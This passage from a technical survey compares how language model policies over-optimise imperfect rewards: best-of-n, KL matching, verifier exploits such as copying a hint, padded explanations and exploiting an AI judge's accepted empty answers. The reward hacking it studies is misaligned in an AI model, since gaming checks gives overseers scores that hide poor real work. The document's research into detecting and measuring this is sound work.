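| 4 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Human approval has the larger gap at d = 2, but the AI judge has the larger gap at d = 4. The order changes at about d = 2.7, so two careful studies, one measuring below that point and one above it, would reach opposite conclusions.

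### Choosing the best of n outputs

Developers can also apply pressure without training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n outputs for the same prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, but users see a different mix of outputs, and KL can measure that difference. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so d is about 1.35.

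Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is an upper bound, and that the true KL can be much lower. In their example, a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, one of which scores higher. With n = 16, selection returns the better output almost every time, but KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when ties are rare and the model seldom writes the same output twice, as with long chatbot replies.

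Pass/fail verifiers impose a similar ceiling on KL because they can't rank the outputs they accept. If half of a model's programs pass the visible tests, and one of those is chosen at random, KL stays below 0.69 no matter how many programs the model writes.

Selection also can't change the share of a task's passing programs that are wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's programs for one task are correct, 20% are wrong but pass, and 20% fail. The gap for a single program is 20 points. With n = 16, nearly every selected program passes and 75% are correct, so the gap is 25 points. A larger n would barely change the gap.

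### How the reference score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues provided the standard account of how real performance changes with optimisation pressure. Collecting enough labels from people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models and used the large one as the reference for real performance.

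The reference score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy score continued to climb. If the starting score counts as zero, the reference score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early improvement and β the later decline. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives a reference score of 0.8 at d = 1, 1.25 at d = 2.5 and 0.8 again at d = 4.

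Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization pressure. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap and their reference scores peaked at almost the same KL.

These formulas don't predict the gap itself. That would also require a formula for the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find one that fitted well.

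Gao and colleagues' synthetic reference also leaves out human error. A reply that misleads people counts as good if the large reward model scores it highly. They call this their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another to represent the difference between a proxy and real people.

Later studies found similar patterns with other references. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on recorded preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's verdicts well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. When the KL limit was loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of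 one pass through the training data.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings to predict the gain in human-rated quality as A√KL + B × KL, the same form as the best-of-n formula. They estimate A and B from repeated ratings of existing outputs, so a developer can make the prediction before optimising anything. But they checked it only up to a KL of 0.10, and even choosing the better of two outputs gives a KL of 0.19 by the usual formula. The method therefore can't predict where quality will peak.

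Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how much pressure a reward model can withstand given the amount of data behind it. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once KL passes roughly log M, more pressure brings little further benefit and may do harm. Developers can allow more KL when they have more data, but the allowance grows slowly.

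The tests used proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak reference score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%. The tests relied on best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of outputs, without human labels or policy training.

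This can make it misleading to compare gaps at equal KL. A reward model trained on 600 comparisons may already be past its peak when one trained on 300,000 is still improving. The first would look easier to game, but the difference might come entirely from the amount of data.

### When a pass/fail verifier favours exploits

A pass/fail verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and to an exploit that passes. Moya and colleagues show that training can still favour either one over the other.

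In their simplest example, a model has three possible answers to a question: a correct one, an exploit and one that the verifier rejects. The logarithm of the odds of the exploit against the correct answer changes at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p_G is the probability of the correct answer, p_H is the probability of the exploit, and p is their sum. If the exploit starts at 40% and the correct answer at 30%, the rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the exploit gains ground. If the starting probabilities are reversed, the correct answer gains ground instead. Training reinforces whatever the model already writes, which gives the more common answer an advantage.

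In a language model, learning one answer also affects the probability of others. Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the exploits' share of accepted answers:

- Hack bias is the contribution that existing exploits make to each update. It is never negative, and it tends to grow as exploits become more common.
- Leakage is the side effect of learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones. It is positive if this also favours exploits over correct answers, and negative if it does the opposite.

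The exploits' share grows whenever the sum of the two is positive. Negative leakage can therefore stop the growth or reverse it.

In simulations, correctness improved along with the reward when exploits made up 10% of the starting policy's accepted answers. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The same verifier could therefore look safe with one starting policy and badly gamed with another.

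Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers.

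After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the starting model had reproduced the mixture it learned from, the gap between these rates would have grown from about 30 points to 97. That mixture did not favor exploits, so leakage may explain the result. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying every rule.

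The mathematical analysis assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. Adding tests during training would violate the first assumption, and unfair tests would violate the second.

### Why equal KL isn't equal pressure

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did, both to improve the reference score and to reach the point where it declined. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same KL, best-of-n had usually moved further towards its peak, or past it, than reinforcement learning had.

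KL also counts changes that have nothing to do with the reward. If a policy starts writing "big" instead of "large", its KL rises even if both scores stay the same. A change that adds little KL can also alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for comparing runs of one method but shouldn't be used to compare different methods.

In theory, the two methods can be equivalent. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues showing that, in the limit, best-of-n matches the best possible policy under a KL constraint. Real training may fall well short. With a reward model as the reference, policies that Choi and colleagues trained with DPO gained about half as much as ideal optimisation would have at the same KL.

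Comparing gaps at equal KL can mislead even within reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the reference score, so the same reward had a larger gap at the same KL. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which used a different training objective, found severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar KL values without immediate collapse.

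### Choosing a matching rule

Researchers could match the rewards in at least five ways:

| Match on | What is equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Distance from the starting policy | How much of the change affects the reward |
| Training steps | Number of updates | How much the policy learns from each update |
| Compute | Computing cost of the run | Number of outputs scored |
| Proxy gain | Rise in the training score | What a point means, and how far the score can still rise |
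| Normal stopping point | Use of each reward's usual practice | Pressure, and how closely developers watch for gaming |

Policies trained for the same number of steps can differ greatly in how much they learn. Arunkumar and colleagues trained every policy for 150 steps, but one policy, rewarded only for its final decision, soon reached the maximum reward and learned from only 13 of those steps.

Training steps also can't measure pressure when nothing is trained, as in SpecBench, where a search procedure selects among programs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes another such case, in which developers revised a system's prompt. After one revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

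Comparing gaps at equal compute suits a developer with a fixed budget. Suppose the budget covers either 1,000 outputs scored by a large AI judge or 50,000 checked by a few quick tests. The policy has many more chances to find a fault in the tests, so a larger gap wouldn't show that the tests are worse for a given amount of optimisation. Equal compute is harder to apply to human feedback because it mostly uses people's time.

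Equal proxy gain has a simple interpretation:

growth in gap = proxy gain − reference gain.

If two proxies each rise by 20 points, and their references rise by 15 and 5, the gaps grow by 5 and 15 points. Less of the second proxy's rise reflects real progress. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score than at the same KL, though reinforcement learning had a larger gap early on but later reached a higher reference score.

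This rule requires proxy scores in comparable units. It also fails if one score starts near its maximum, since a policy that already passes 95% of tests can't gain another 20 points.

Comparing each reward at its normal stopping point is best for questions about deployed models, but the result then depends on developers' habits as well as on the rewards. In the invented example above, if developers stop at d = 2 with human approval and d = 4 with an AI judge, the gaps are 8 and 24 points. If the stopping points are swapped, the gaps are 16 and 6 points. Developers who check a reference during training can also stop near its peak, so a small gap may reflect careful monitoring more than a good reward.

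Comparing the gaps at equal proxy gain is usually the most informative choice if the policies start from the same model and train on the same tasks with the same algorithm. Wahi also suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimisation, to separate the proxy's initial error from what optimisation added.

Researchers can rely less on any one rule for choosing the comparison point by measuring the proxy and reference scores at several points and publishing both curves. If one reward has the larger gap throughout the range tested, the exact point matters little. If the reward with the larger gap changes within that range, researchers have to state the optimization pressure at which any claim about which reward is gamed more holds.

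## What is learned when several rewards are measured against one reference?

Gaps from separate studies can differ just because the studies use different references. A few studies avoid this problem by measuring several rewards against the same reference. The most thorough is the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, who could calculate the true score of every output exactly.

### How the exact score works

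In this experiment, an access-control program allows or blocks requests from AI agents, such as a request to send an email. Its decision depends on ten facts, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains a password. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

Each fact has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and the researchers could work out the decision for every one. To test whether some of the facts explain a decision, they hold those facts fixed and vary the others in every possible way. If the decision never changes, the fixed facts are sufficient, and they form a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any one of them would let the decision change.

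Suppose a program blocks a request only when an intern sends a password to a public website. For such a request, the minimal sufficient reason consists of the role, the password and the destination. The true score combines precision, the share of cited facts that are relevant, with recall, the share of the minimal reason that the explanation cites:

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

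An explanation that cites exactly those three facts scores 1. One that also cites five irrelevant facts has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. The full formula also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If a decision has several minimal reasons, a fact is relevant if it belongs to any of them, and recall is measured against the reason that the explanation covers best.

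### Seven faulty rewards

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven rewards, each with one deliberate fault:

- The outcome-only reward checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency reward checks how far the cited facts settle the decision, and ignores irrelevant extras.
- The recall-only reward checks how much of a minimal reason the explanation cites, and also ignores extras.
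- The noisy reward randomly misreads whether the explanation cites each fact, at a rate of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse reward can't tell certain related facts apart, such as three facts about the message's contents.
- The outdated reward uses a copy of the access-control program with one rule missing.
- The AI judge reads the explanation and lists the facts it cites, in place of the program that normally does this.

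Before training, the researchers audited the rewards on explanations they had constructed. Some cited exactly the right facts, some cited only half of them, and others cited every fact or none. The outcome-only reward had a selection error of 0.504, which is no better than chance. The sufficiency reward had a selection error of 0.208, because it doesn't detect unnecessary facts. Removing one important rule changed 10% of decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042, so a reward can be wrong about many decisions and still rank explanations well.

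The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps on each reward, and on the exact score as a control. They tested each policy on 96 requests to access-control programs that it hadn't seen in training. The true score before training was 0.731.

The selection errors in the table come from a second audit, which used the same kinds of requests as training and also covered the AI judge. A positive average error means the reward overrates explanations. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs that differed only in random seed.

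| Training reward | Selection error | Average error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score (control) | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
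| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |

The two control runs differ by 0.067 although their reward was identical, so small differences between the other rows may be chance.

The sufficiency reward produced the clearest gaming. In its first run, described in the first section, the reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became shorter, so a developer watching only their length would have missed this padding. The recall-only reward also led to padding.

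The outcome-only reward failed differently. It soon gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from. The reward was 1.000 and the true score ended at 0.714, a gap of about 0.29. That is slightly larger than the sufficiency reward's final gap of 0.27, but most of it was there from the start, and the policy hadn't learned to exploit anything. Comparing only the final gaps would have suggested that the two rewards had much the same problem.

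The AI judge did no measurable harm, since its policy scored 0.865 and the controls averaged 0.871. But this judge's task was easy because it only had to list the facts that an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the score from the exact rules. A judge that has to decide whether a legal argument is sound can make many more kinds of mistake. The result also comes from a single run.

### Why the sign of the error matters

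Overrating every explanation by the same amount would do no harm, because training depends on the differences between scores. When the reward also ranks explanations wrongly, it matters whether it overrates or underrates them. A reward that overrates padded explanations trains the policy to pad more. A reward that underrates good explanations fails to reinforce some of the policy's good work, but doesn't necessarily teach it a bad habit.

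As described earlier, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that overrating did 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error. They fitted this formula separately to the rewards that overrate and those that underrate:

loss of true score ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with something to learn from.

The slope was 1.81 for rewards that overrate and 0.77 for rewards that underrate. The last term has a large effect on this comparison. The sufficiency reward and the 15% noisy reward had similar selection errors and did about the same damage, but the policy learned from only 55% to 66% of the steps with the sufficiency reward and from all of them with the noisy one. Refitting the published figures without the last term reverses the order, giving slopes of about 0.60 for overrating and 0.76 for underrating.

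Overrating therefore did more damage per useful training step, but not per run. Whether a reward overrated or underrated told more about the kind of failure than about the amount of damage, since padding appeared only with rewards that overrate.

The sign of a reward's error can also depend on which outputs researchers use to measure it. The AI judge underrated the constructed explanations by 0.067 on average, but it overrated the untrained policy's own explanations, giving them 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Because of this overrating, the researchers had informally expected the policy to game the judge.

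### What replicated and what didn't

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on the sufficiency reward lowered the true score relative to the control in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The policies again cited more facts than the controls. The outdated reward again did less damage than the sufficiency reward wherever the researchers tried both.

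Of the two rewards that encouraged padding, the sufficiency reward was slightly more damaging in the original experiment, but this order did not replicate. In the matching new runs, the drop was 0.122 with the recall-only reward and 0.083 with the sufficiency reward. The difference between the two rewards was too small to rule out chance in either experiment.

The size of the damage didn't replicate either. The sufficiency reward did much less damage in the new runs. So did the 15% noisy reward, which originally caused a loss of about 0.21 but now caused losses of only 0.018 and 0.012. But the sufficiency reward's gap stayed between 0.14 and 0.31 throughout. In one run with the model Phi-3.5-mini, the gap was 0.22 and the loss only 0.017. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that a reward has done much damage.

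The control runs were essential for interpreting these results. With an earlier training setup that didn't limit the size of updates, one policy trained on the exact score collapsed to 0.401. Without control runs, researchers would probably have blamed a similar collapse on a faulty reward.

Even an exactly calculated score can favour the wrong behaviour, because its designers still have to choose how much to penalise irrelevant facts. The researchers tested six models on 80 requests to real access-control programs. The model trained on the sufficiency reward still cited nearly everything, yet it had the highest average true score, 0.779. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but the score clearly failed to expose the padding.

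The experiment covered only one kind of task, tested no policy larger than 4 billion parameters, and had no human raters. A program identified the facts each explanation cited, and the researchers checked that program with an AI model, not with people. Several of the rewards, including the AI judge, had only one run in the original experiment.

### Programs and AI judges on the same mathematics problems

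*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a programmatic reward with rewards that added an AI judge to the same program. The program matched a policy's answers to mathematics problems against an answer key, and the judge rechecked every answer the program had rejected. GPT-4o checked the outputs of all the policies during training. Its labels had closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000 ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.93.

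A reward that is hard to game can still produce a weaker policy than a more lenient reward. More than 99% of the answers the program accepted were right, but such programs also rejected 14% of right answers, for instance because the format was unexpected. The policy trained on the program alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and adding an ordinary AI judge raised the average to 57.3%.

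Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. The policy trained with the improved judge learned to game it, and its best score during training was only 55.6%.

This design can't show how the judge would perform alone, because the combined reward accepts everything the program accepts. GPT-4o may also be less reliable on answers that a policy has learned to write for another AI model.

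*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers an explanation for why the more accurate judge was easier to game. The researchers trained policies against seven AI judges, including the two that Huang and colleagues had compared, and used an answer-matching program as the reference. The program agreed with a blind human check on 195 of 200 answers. For every judge, the researchers trained policies from the same three starting points, so differences between the judges couldn't come from the policies' initial behavior.

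On hard problems, the policies gamed the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate overall, but it was also more likely to accept certain empty answers. To predict which of these a policy would exploit first, the researchers calculated

exposure = outputs per step × share that use the empty answer × share of those the judge accepts.

If a policy writes 256 outputs per step, 2% of them use a particular empty answer, and the judge accepts half of those, then that answer's exposure is about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where gaming occurred, the policy first exploited the empty answer with the highest exposure. In six of those runs, this was not the answer the judge was most likely to accept.

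The researchers had deliberately trained the starting policies on the empty answers, which made up about a quarter of the training examples in most runs. Without them, no gaming appeared within 300 steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which weakness a policy exploits than about how often policies game judges in practice.

Problem difficulty also mattered. Gaming occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and planted answers, but in none of the 12 that used easy ones. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. If one study tested a judge on easy problems and another tested a program on hard ones, the judge could look safer just because its problems were easier.

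### Do reward models share a reference with the others?

Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on all three kinds of automatic reward: reward models, programs and AI judges. Only the programs and the AI judges share a reference, which is accuracy on test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy with program | Accuracy with AI judge |
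|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation is the method the researchers propose. It steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly.

Without a safeguard, the policy trained on the AI judge finished 71 points behind the policy trained on the program. The gap was 17 points with a KL penalty and 8 with gradient regularisation, so the same two rewards can look very different or fairly similar depending on the training method. Each condition was run only once, but a smaller model trained three times in each condition showed the same ordering.

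The comparison favours the programmatic reward because that reward and the accuracy test both match the final answer against a key, so the reward is close to being measured against itself. Neither can detect bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. The AI judge was also at a disadvantage because it was a small model, about the size of the policy it was judging.

The reward models were trained and tested on other tasks, with other references. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model supplied both the preferences for training and the final verdicts. For general instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both. These results can't be placed in the table above. They also don't measure how far policies game human approval, because no people supplied preferences or verdicts.

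### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains policies on all three kinds of reward (human approval, an AI judge and a program) and compares them with one reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only AI judges, and Wen and colleagues trained their policy for the programming task only on the two-test reward.

A fair comparison could build on the shared set of Python functions suggested earlier:

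1. Researchers make four copies of one model. They train the first on a reward model fitted to the verdicts of hurried programmers, the second on an AI judge and the third on a few visible tests. The fourth stays untrained.
2. All four copies write programs for the same new problems.
3. Hurried programmers, the reward model, the AI judge and the visible tests each score every program.
4. Experts with no time limit also examine every program, without knowing which copy wrote it. The researchers run tests that played no part in training, and another expert settles any case where the first expert and the tests disagree.

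Scoring every program with every reward source would help distinguish a weak reward from a policy that has learned to exploit it. Suppose the AI judge accepts 20% of the untrained model's wrong programs, 25% of those from the policy trained on visible tests and 45% of those from the policy trained on the judge. The judge accepted some wrong programs before any training, but most of the increase from 20% to 45% appears only in the policy trained on it.

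The untrained copy shows which errors existed before training. A fifth copy, trained on a large separate set of tests, would be a control like the one in the access-control experiment.

### How many outputs would it need?

Suppose the researchers want to be able to tell a false-pass rate of 20% from one of 30%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of wrong outputs needed from each policy is approximately

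n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. A slightly more exact formula gives 293.

Only wrong outputs count towards this number. Each policy has to write roughly 1,170 programs if a quarter of them are wrong and about 2,900 if only a tenth are, so better policies require larger studies.

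Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 wrong programs per policy, which means sampling nearly 4,400 programs for each if a quarter are wrong. With 100 wrong outputs, roughly the number behind each false-pass rate in Wen and colleagues' study, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between two separate groups. Comparing three sources in pairs creates three chances of a false alarm, and keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the requirement for the original comparison from about 290 wrong programs to about 390.

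The experts' time would be the main expense. The four copies would write 1,170 programs each, or 4,680 in total. If an expert spent 20 minutes on each one, the work would take 1,560 hours, about ten times the 150 hours of human evaluation that Wen and colleagues report.

These numbers are enough to compare particular trained policies, but not necessarily the rewards that trained them. In the access-control experiment, the two control runs with the same reward ended 0.067 apart, so a comparison based on one run per source could easily mislead. The researchers could instead train five policies on each source and take 234 programs from each policy. The experts would have no more programs to read, and the results would show how much the false-pass rate varies from run to run. If it varies a lot, extra training runs would help more than extra programs from the same policies.
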